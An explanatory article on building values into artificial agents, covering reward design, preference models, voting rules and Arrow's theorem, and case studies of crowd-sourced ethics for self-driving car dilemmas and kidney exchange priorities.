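# Building values into artificial agents: learned norms, voting on values, and multi-objective rewards

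## What it means to build values into an agent

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave towards people and other machines, and of how to build machines that behave that way. Value alignment, a neighbouring field that overlaps heavily with it, aims to build AI systems whose behaviour fits human values. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) find that the fields differ mainly in their attitude to philosophy, since machine ethicists often try to build in a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and alignment researchers do so less often. Both groups work on agents, which are programs that choose actions, often many in sequence, to reach a goal. Some researchers call these programs "moral agents", meaning only that their actions can help or harm people and that their designers can influence those effects. The term doesn't require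 the programs to be held responsible for what they do.

### Actions, rewards and policies

A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat might find the floor dirty at eleven at night. It can start now or wait until seven in the morning. Either way, it has a 90% chance of cleaning the floor and a 10% chance of jamming on the rug, which ends the job. The designer awards 10 points for a clean floor and nothing for anything else.

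This is a small Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of sequential choice. It has states (the hour and the condition of the floor), actions (start or wait), a probability for each possible next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "start whenever the floor is dirty" or "start only in the morning."

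To compare policies, designers add up the rewards along the way, and later rewards often count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. The expected return is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If γ is 0.9 and the night counts as one step, starting now has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. So the best policy is to vacuum at eleven at night. The arithmetic is correct, but the designer didn't include the neighbours in the reward.

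In reinforcement learning, the agent finds a good policy by trial and error, without knowing beforehand how likely each outcome is. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state and updates an entry after each try. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the returns instead. The designer usually sets the rewards, but inverse reinforcement learning infers them from someone's behaviour.

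A designer who wants the robot to take account of the neighbours can use a reward vector, which has a separate reward for each objective. Starting now might earn 9 for cleaning and −5 for quiet, while waiting might earn 8.1 and 0. Designers usually combine these rewards into a single number with a weighted sum, multiplying each reward by a weight and adding the results. With a weight of 1 on cleaning, any weight above 0.18 on quiet makes the robot wait. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) gives the example of a car at a speed bump. Its passenger is thrifty, is in no hurry and has a bad back, so the weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. Braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0, so the car brakes.

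Choosing the policy with the highest weighted sum of scores can rule out a balanced compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and comfort. The third is Pareto-efficient, because neither of the others does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. But no pair of non-negative weights will select it. If the weights add up to one, its weighted sum is always 4, while at least one of the other policies gets 5 or more.

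### Preferences, norms and values

The robot's owner would like it to run at eleven at night so that the floor is clean by morning. This is a preference, a ranking of one option above another. The house rules forbid noisy appliances after ten, which is a norm. The rule comes from a concern for other people's sleep, which is a value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines values as what people care about and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. The value explains why running the robot at eleven is against the rules. It also helps with cases that nobody considered when writing the rule, such as a silent mopping robot at midnight.

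Norms and values also differ in their logic. Knoks and Slavkovik explain that right and wrong do not come in degrees and leave no neutral ground between them, while good and bad come in degrees, allow for neutral cases, and depend on the available alternatives. In practice, an engineer would naturally treat a norm as a constraint on what the agent may do and a value as a score that can be higher or lower.

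Most of the data that designers collect are preferences rather than norms or values, and this has drawn criticism. A ranking records what somebody chose but not why. Edelman and colleagues observe that when a person puts career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a preference is at best a proxy for the value behind it. Economists have tried to repair the data by excluding choices made under addiction or by correcting for known biases. But somebody then has to decide which conditions count as distorting, and Edelman and colleagues reply that this can't be determined from the preferences themselves.

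The reply seems right. It is a reason to interpret preference data carefully, but not much of a reason to stop collecting them, because the alternative of spelling out acceptable behaviour is hard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising such behaviour than at specifying it. For example, someone who can only vaguely define a considerate robot can quickly say which of two robots is more considerate.

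### From comparisons to scores

An answer to the question which of two options is better is a pairwise comparison. The Bradley–Terry model is the most common way to turn a pile of such answers into scores. It gives each option i a positive strength πᵢ, and sets the chance that i wins against j at

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An option with strength 3 therefore beats an option with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. In machine learning the same formula usually appears with the logarithm of the strength as the score, sᵢ = log πᵢ:

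P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.1 gives 75%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make people's actual answers as likely as possible.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The rival Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, and in practice the two models usually give very similar results.

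The model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at three to one and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at six to one, even if nobody compared A with C. This is convenient because a few comparisons are enough to predict many others. It also means that every option must be measured on a single scale.

A second difficulty is that the percentages are ambiguous. A 75% chance may describe one person who wavers or four people with firm views, three on one side and one on the other, and the formula treats these cases alike. Halpern and colleagues complain that standard practice in RLHF, which trains a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to human comparisons, mistakes real disagreement for noise around a shared opinion. One person's errors are not always random either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list systematic errors, such as the effect of how a question is framed, that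 formulas of this kind do not capture.

### Many people, one choice

If the disagreement is real, someone has to decide how to combine the answers, which is a question about voting. A voting rule is any procedure that turns many people's rankings into one collective choice. *Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026) gives an example with three voters and four options. Two voters rank the options a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, c, d, a.

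| Option | Head-to-head votes won | Borda points | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 6 | 6/9 |
| b | 2 | 7 | 7/9 |
| c | 1 | 4 | 4/9 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1/9 |

Option a beats every other option by two votes to one, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority against each rival. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many of these majority contests they win, so it also ranks a first. Under the Borda count, with four options, each voter gives 3 points to their favourite, then 2, 1 and 0 to the rest. An option's Borda score is its points divided by the most it could have received, which equals the share of comparisons it wins against the other options, averaged over voters. Option b has the highest Borda score, because one voter ranks a last and nobody ranks b lower than second.

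Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner at all. Let three voters rank three options as follows:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Among three voters, two may prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. The Copeland rule and the Borda count both produce a three-way tie in this case. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives all three options the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair, although the actual split is two to one.

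The argument for always choosing the Condorcet winner, when there is one, is stability, since no challenger could defeat that option in a straight majority vote. The best-known argument against comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates it with one of Condorcet's own examples. Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and also beats C, but B wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. Saari argues that some of these voters cancel out. Thirty of them split evenly over three rankings that form a cycle, so each option comes first, second and third equally often, and three more split evenly over the reverse cycle. If these 33 are set aside as a tie, 28 of the remaining 48 voters put B first and 20 put A first. Both arguments have able defenders and the dispute is still open, so a designer who picks Borda or Copeland is taking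 a side.

One might hope for a better rule that avoids all such trouble. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that there is none, at least by the standards he set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- It works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
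- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and not on where they place other options.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

The election with options a to d shows how the Borda count violates the last condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the third voter changes their ballot from b, c, d, a to b, a, c, d, every voter still ranks a and b in the same order as before. But the winner changes from b to a, which now has 8 Borda points to b's 7.

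Arrow's result does not show that all voting rules are equally bad, and some philosophers think its conditions are stronger than anyone should want. Arrow himself called them value judgments. The usual response is to relax the independence condition and choose carefully among the rules that remain. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for AI. In one of its examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three reasonable rules produce three different rankings with three different winners. Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to ask people for grades instead of rankings, because his framework admits only rankings.

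### Written rules and learned values

Early machine ethicists mostly tried to turn a principle from moral philosophy, such as Kant's categorical imperative, into an algorithm. Allen, Smit and Wallach called this approach "top-down" in a 2005 paper. According to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), it assumes that people already know enough about ethics and only have to translate it into a program. Its main appeal is that engineers can formally check whether a program obeys its rules. However, the approach has a problem when two rules conflict. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes one answer, a system called Ethicaa, in which agents follow a ranked list of ethical principles that somebody still has to write.

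Bottom-up methods start from examples, so no one has to state a moral theory. The language model Delphi, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites as a typical case, learned from 1.7 million human moral judgments and predicts such judgments better than standard language models do. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the best defence an agent trained on human feedback can give for a decision is that it maximised the reward, and that its good behaviour may not carry over to a new environment.

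Hybrid systems combine the two approaches. GenEth, a system for dilemmas in medical ethics, learns explicit rules from experts' judgments about cases, and people can read those rules.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) gives a rough count of the work that uses reinforcement learning. The review searched seven databases, got 605 hits, and kept only papers that appeared before 4 January 2024. It is unclear how many it kept, because the introduction gives 62 and the account of the selection gives 48. Most of this work is bottom-up and some is hybrid. Thirteen papers use several objectives, seven use inverse reinforcement learning or a variant, three use constraints, and fourteen use ordinary reinforcement learning, with a little overlap. Changing the reward function is by far the most common approach, used in 22 papers. The counts are almost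 three years old, and output was rising when they stopped, with a peak in 2023, so they are better evidence of the field's methods than of its current size.

Some of those habits are worrying. Few teams test their agents in the same environments, and most compare an ethical agent with a baseline that has no ethics in it, so it is not very surprising when the ethical agent does better. Vishwanath and colleagues often found it hard to see what made the task ethical rather than a matter of safety or taste. Most of the papers also don't state whose ethics the agent is supposed to follow.

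### Three questions

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" are coarse labels. If a designer writes every reward by hand but the agent learns its behaviour by trial and error, it is not obvious which label fits. We can learn more about a system by asking three plainer questions.

The values may come from the designer, experts, a crowd of paid volunteers or the people whom the system will affect. Conitzer and colleagues add that the task people are given also matters, since the same person can give different results when comparing two outputs, grading them or writing down a principle.

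The system needs a way to settle conflicts between people and between values. A voting rule can settle conflicts between people, a set of weights can settle conflicts between values, and a ranked list of principles can settle either kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people concerned negotiate standards they can all accept than add up their preferences. Often nobody deliberately chooses a method, and the training formula settles the conflict by default.

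An agent that has learned a norm won't necessarily follow it. If a vacuum cleaner only loses points for noise, and the weight on quiet is 0.1, it will still start at eleven at night, because starting then scores 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and the alternative scores 8.1. A constraint rules out the late start altogether, even on nights when the neighbours are away.

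## A voting system for self-driving car dilemmas

Suppose the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and it must either hit a wall and kill its three passengers or swerve and kill an athlete who is crossing on a red light. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that makes such choices by vote. Philosophers haven't agreed on a principle for settling these cases, so the program relies on models of how 1.3 million members of the public would choose.

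The public's answers come from the Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers set up to learn how people judge self-driving car dilemmas. Visitors see two possible outcomes of a brake failure, each killing a different group, and click on the one they prefer. A session has 13 of these dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In some dilemmas, the car can spare either law-abiding bystanders or jaywalkers, and according to MIT News most people spared the law-abiding. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the website, realised that they could also use the data to automate decisions. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 per voter.

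### From comparisons to a decision

The system works in four steps. The first is to collect the comparisons and describe every outcome by 23 numbers, or features. These record whether the characters at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total and of each of 20 types (man, pregnant woman, female doctor, dog and so on).

In the second step, a computer learns a weight for each feature from each voter's answers. If β is a voter's list of weights and x is the list of features of an outcome, the outcome's average score for that voter is the weighted sum β·x. The system uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the rival of Bradley–Terry. It assumes that each time the voter judges an outcome, a random error with a variance of ½ shifts the score. The chance that the voter prefers X to Z is then

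P(X over Z) = Φ(β·(X − Z))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84%, and a lead of 2 gives 98%. If the voter chose X₁ over Z₁, X₂ over Z₂ and so on, the computer looks for the weights that maximise the log-likelihood

L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β·(Xⱼ − Zⱼ))

This function is concave, so the search can't get stuck on a peak that is lower than the highest one. That makes it practical to fit 1.3 million separate models.

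A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the third step replaces them with one. Noothigattu and colleagues average the voters' weights, and they prove that no other single model of this type comes closer to the average of the voters' scores. In the fourth step, the car uses the averaged weights to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

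The averaged model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the outcomes, and we can read each probability as the share of an imaginary electorate that holds that ranking. A theorem about the result of applying an ordinary voting rule to this electorate justifies calling the system a vote, even though nobody counts any ballots.

It depends on a relation called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that places a above b has at least as much support as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In this example, a swap-dominates b:

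| Ranking with a above b | Support | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 25% | b, a, c | 15% |
| a, c, b | 30% | b, c, a | 10% |
| c, a, b | 12% | c, b, a | 8% |

Now consider any voting rule with two modest properties. It treats all options alike, and moving an option up in somebody's ranking never hurts it. Suppose this rule selects b but not a, and then the surplus voters in each row (10%, 20% and 4% of the electorate) swap a and b on their ballots. This only moves b up and a down, so b must still win and a must still lose. But the new electorate is the old one with the names a and b swapped, so a rule that treats options alike must now select a. This contradiction shows that the rule can't select b without also selecting a.

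In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an option with a higher average score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. The top-scoring option therefore wins or ties for first place under the Borda count, the Copeland rule, plurality voting (most first places wins) and most other familiar rules. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) obtain similar results from weaker kinds of dominance, such as beating the other option in a straight majority vote. They point out that this lets a designer defend a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules at once.

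The model also makes decisions stable. Suppose half of an electorate ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half ranks them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count selects x. If u and v become unavailable, it selects y, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the Borda count or the Copeland rule is applied to their model, because the model gives each option a score that doesn't depend on which other options are available.

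This avoids Arrow's theorem in a sense, because Arrow required a procedure to work for any combination of rankings that people might have. An electorate described by a single set of scores can't have majority preferences that run in a circle, so the voting rule never has to handle them. Real voters may well have such preferences, but the averaging in the third step removes them. The paper's theorem therefore shows that the rules give the same result when applied to the averaged model, but not that they would do so when applied to the voters' actual preferences.

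### What the tests measured

Nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would vote on a new dilemma, so Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they had chosen. They held one Borda vote over five options with the true weights and another with the learned weights, then counted how often the winners matched. A winner picked at random would match 20% of the time.

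| Simulated voters | Features | Match with 30 comparisons each | Match with 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The Moral Machine is harder than any of these settings, with 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter. When there are fewer comparisons than features, many sets of weights will usually predict all of a voter's answers correctly, and multiplying those weights by ten raises the likelihood of the answers further. Something other than the answers, such as a penalty on large weights, then has to determine the result. The simulated voters also follow the model exactly, which real people don't.

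Later evidence on real people is discouraging. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model for each of 200 unusually active Moral Machine users, with an average of 69 comparisons each. The models correctly predicted 60.1% of held-back choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding squared features or interactions between features made the predictions slightly worse.

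Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few, but expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Their simulations give this some support. With 30 comparisons each, doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised the match by five points. They also cite Kim and others, who improved predictions on the same data by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each voter's answers help estimate everyone else's weights. However, only random errors cancel out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) warns that aggregated preferences can't represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate, which is true when the models err in the same direction.

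The second test used the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 dilemmas, the researchers compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda vote among the individual voter models, estimating that winner by sampling voters. Agreement fell gradually from 98.2% with two options to 95.1% with ten, which is impressive for such a crude shortcut. But the test only checks how well averaging reproduces the vote, not whether the choices are morally right. It doesn't even show whether they match what people want, because both methods use the same learned weights and can agree perfectly when those weights are wrong.

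### When the average and the vote disagree

With two options, the averaged model and the vote disagreed in about one dilemma in 55. To see how this can happen, suppose three voters care about the number of lives spared and whether the people spared were crossing legally. Option X spares two people who were crossing illegally, so its features are (2, 0). Option Y spares one person who was crossing legally, so its features are (1, 1).

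| | Weights | Score of X | Score of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Voter 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Voter 3 | (1, 4) | 2 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Averaged weights | (1, 1.33) | 2 | 2.33 | 37% |

Two of the three voters favour X, and their mean probability of preferring X is about 56%, so X would win a vote among the voter models under any ordinary rule. But the averaged weights favour Y, by 2.33 to 2. Swap-dominance doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that every rule would choose Y once the three voters' models have been averaged into one.

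One could defend Y by arguing that voter 3 cares more. The three voters' scores add up to 7 for Y and 6 for X, so Y gives more total satisfaction. Wojtowicz and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia, who helped design the original system, prove more generally that if everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of the same features, following the averaged weights maximises total welfare. On this view, the system is a utilitarian calculation, and a utilitarian would side with it when it disagrees with the majority.

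The defence works only if the weights measure how much people care, on a scale that is the same for everyone, and they probably don't. The model assumes random errors of the same size for every voter, so the overall size of a voter's weights reflects how consistent the answers are. Someone who applies a simple rule to every dilemma will get larger weights than someone who agonises over each case and sometimes wavers, but that gives us little reason to think the first person cares more. If we shrink voter 3's weights so that all three lists have the same geometric length, the averaged weights become about (0.75, 0.32), and X wins by 1.50 to 1.07. The outcome therefore depends on a choice of scale that the comparisons can't determine.

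### The tyranny of the majority

Giving everyone's weights the same length creates a different problem. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study a population with a majority and a minority, each with its own shared set of weights. They treat each set as a vector, give all vectors equal length, and examine how often the minority's choice wins in dilemmas where the groups disagree.

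Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share. If the arrows of the majority and a 20% minority are at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, and by the geometry of the model the minority wins about 16% of those disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, they disagree on five-sixths of all dilemmas and the minority wins only 6% of the disputes. The minority wins a smaller share as disagreement grows because adding a little of one arrow to another that points in nearly the opposite direction mostly shortens it and hardly turns it.

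The minority does even worse when people report their weights strategically. A minority of 20% can turn the averaged arrow by at most 14.5 degrees from whatever the majority reports, and the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction to bring the average back to exactly what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its report. No equilibrium exists when the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed.

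The result about honest voters seems the more serious of the two for this system. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since the plan to automate decisions came after the website. They also answered questions about cases, whereas people in the model report their weights directly. Strategy would matter more if a manufacturer announced that next year's answers would guide its cars' decisions. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of two uniform groups is unrealistic, but the geometry doesn't obviously depend on it.

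They consider two replacements for the average. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in their two-group population it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random, gives a 20% minority its way in 20% of disputes and gives nobody a reason to lie. Critics find it unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that it can lose almost all achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal and most people lean slightly the other way. They didn't find this pattern in the Moral Machine data or the three other datasets they examined.

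### Sharing out many decisions

A single decision between two deaths leaves little room for compromise, but a long series of decisions leaves more because different groups can get their way at different times. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) point out that if 51% of voters always agree and the most popular option always wins, the other 49% may never get what they want. They look for rules under which a group of voters who agree with each other gets its way in a share of the decisions at least about as large as its share of the voters.

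The Method of Equal Shares uses imaginary money to give each group of voters a proportional share of the decisions. Every voter gets a budget of 1, every decision has the same price, and voters pay only for outcomes they approve. With ten voters and ten decisions, the price is 1. If seven voters always want one thing and three always want another, the seven can pay for seven decisions before their money runs out, and the three can pay for the remaining three. The number of decisions must be known in advance, which rules the method out for cars. A related rule, Sequential Phragmén, decides each case as it arrives. Its guarantee is weaker, since a decision counts towards a group's share if even one member approves it.

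Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained one model for each of 197 countries, and in each of 100 rounds every model voted for its favourite among 100 options. They also trained a single combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. The combined model made the same choice as a simple vote for the most popular option in 84% of rounds, although training of this kind might be expected to blend the countries' views in fair proportion. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally across countries and left the worst-off quarter better off.

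This is good evidence that pooling answers favours the majority, with some qualifications. The combined model learned from pooled answers rather than averaging separately learned weights, so it isn't quite the system Noothigattu and colleagues built. The researchers also selected options on which the countries disagreed strongly, because the countries' preferences on randomly chosen options were typically very similar. They say the results do not show that such models are fit for real use. No proportional rule of this kind can remove the incentive to misreport preferences, so the repair addresses only half of Feffer and colleagues' complaint.

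Taking turns also raises a moral problem. Suppose two cars face identical accidents on the same day. Under a proportional rule, the first car might spare a pedestrian and the second might kill one, because the majority had used up its voting budget. Taking turns may be acceptable when a department hires staff or a council plans its spending, because the same people win some decisions and lose others. But a pedestrian killed in the second accident gets nothing from the next decision, and the family would reasonably ask why identical accidents were decided differently.

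Minority protection is more promising when it applies to policies, which then treat like cases alike. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit, and let groups of voters block the ones they find worst. Under the rule they favour, a group of s people among n voters can be sure of blocking a fraction s/(n − s) of the options if its members disapprove of them. Twenty of 100 voters can therefore block a quarter of the options, and half of the voters can block anything. Voters can't help to block an option they approve of.

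Dong and colleagues ran 60 simulated votes on 100 possible policies, with 137 voters whose weights came from Moral Machine dilemmas. In every vote, at least one policy had unanimous approval. Minorities with veto power in proportion to their size could not have blocked any policy that met a plain majority requirement. This suggests that the majority problem is milder for general policies than for hand-picked dilemmas. But the researchers generated each voter's approvals from the learned weights and did not ask anyone which policies they would accept.

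Wojtowicz and colleagues propose guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare. The system still maximises total welfare, but only among policies that leave nobody below the minimum, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the choice between X and Y, a minimum set at what each person would expect from a coin toss would permit only the coin toss, since any other policy hurts somebody. Over many dilemmas, a policy has more room to offset losses in one with gains in another.

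### Popular opinion as a moral authority

A fair vote could still give the wrong answer. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that when nobody can state the true principles, society's opinion is the best available approximation. They also quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views might produce a morally better system than any one person's views would, because individual mistakes cancel out. This is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging won't remove a prejudice that most people share. The Moral Machine's characters include executives, homeless people and criminals, and if most voters put an executive's life above a homeless person's, the averaged weights will also rank the executive higher.

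Their stronger reply is that the car consults the vote only when every technical means of avoiding the accident has failed and the law doesn't say what to do. They would also like to add ethical principles over time and use the vote only for cases those principles leave open. Putting the law before the vote answers one version of the objection, that a popular majority could override people's legal rights. If the law forbids weighing people by age or sex, the car can't use those features, however people voted.

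But holding the vote only when the law gives no answer doesn't address the objection about why anyone should obey the result. In the cases that remain, somebody will die. Legislators may also have left these cases open deliberately, because they can have good reasons for refusing to rank lives, and a vote would then supply the ranking they refused to write. The car could instead fall back on braking in a straight line or choosing at random, neither of which requires a view about whose life is worth more.

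The best remaining argument for the vote is that people who share the roads should have a say in how cars behave on them. This argument is about legitimacy, so it can hold even if the public is wrong. But it requires the voters to be the people who share those roads, and the Moral Machine's voters are people from all over the world who happened to visit a website. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which Swiss residents' preferences about self-driving cars differed from those of people in other countries. They recommend discussion among the people affected, alongside any vote.

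The designer also has to choose the features before anyone can vote. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that letting gender and profession decide who lives is contentious, and that their data leave out the probability and degree of harm, which a real car would have to consider. Deleting gender from the list would be a moral judgment too, and it might matter more than the votes.

Researchers still use popular opinion as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each language model up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas, measures how strongly nine factors affect its choices, and scores it by its distance from the average human respondent. A model that gave no weight to social status would score worse if the average respondent gave it some.

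## Asking people who should get a kidney or a food donation

Kidney exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands already use computer programs to help decide which patients get a kidney. In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them can trade donors. In the simplest trade, two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Loops of three or four pairs also work, but surgeons must do all the transplants at once so that no donor can back out after his own patient has received a kidney. Finding the best set of loops in a large pool is too hard to do by hand, so a program does it. A committee usually decides how much priority each patient gets, often in an ad hoc way. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried getting those priorities from the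 public instead.

### Eight kinds of patient

The researchers first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, which attributes an allocation policy should and should not consider. Workers named age most often as acceptable, with 80 mentions, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health behaviour such as drinking had 53 mentions, other aspects of health had 44, and dependents had 18. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

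This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, another 289 workers chose which of the two patients should get a single kidney. The survey took them seven minutes on average. Freedman and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers and used the estimated strength of each kind of patient as its weight.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
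| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than a history of cancer did. This scheme is in effect a vote, although Noothigattu and colleagues, who designed the four-step voting method for cars, remark that it involves no voting. Every worker compared every pair, so the share of comparisons a patient won is that patient's Borda score, and with data of this kind the Bradley–Terry model always ranks options in the same order as the Borda count.

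The exchange program uses the weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, based only on medical compatibility. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then picks the one with the highest total weight. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. Only one of those two can trade with the first pair, and the weights determine which. If the program has to choose between a loop of three and a loop of two, it chooses the loop of three, whatever the weights are.

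In 20 simulations of five years each, the program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the weights. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the weights, but when the weights were used to break ties, the program matched healthy 30-year-olds who rarely drank nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers with a history of cancer. Nearly all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

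### Nine to one

Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the strengths as weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, the model gives the young patient nine times the strength, but that doesn't necessarily mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. As with the car study's weights, consistent answers don't necessarily reflect strong feelings. If everyone thought the young patient's claim was slightly stronger and always answered accordingly, the ratio would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues concede that this objection applies to their own top two weights, which differ by a factor of more than four.

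The error would be serious if the program maximised total weight. The weights of the other seven kinds of patient add up to 0.48, so the program would save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank instead of seven patients, one of each other kind. The workers never endorsed such a choice, because nobody asked them to compare one patient with seven. Freedman and colleagues say this is why they use the weights only to break ties.

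Within a tie, the sizes of the weights can still matter. Suppose one solution saves one patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind, while another saves two of the second kind. The weights in the table favour the first solution, by 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that keep the same order but fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and these favour the second solution, by 1.998 to 1.993. Over the simulated years, however, each kind of patient was matched at almost the same rate under both sets of weights. So the objection is correct, but it matters little for this use.

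The results depend almost entirely on the order of the patients, and that order is open to challenge too. A lottery would also break ties, without penalising anyone for drinking. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. They think a real exchange should consult doctors, patients and donors.

### Letting the people involved build the program

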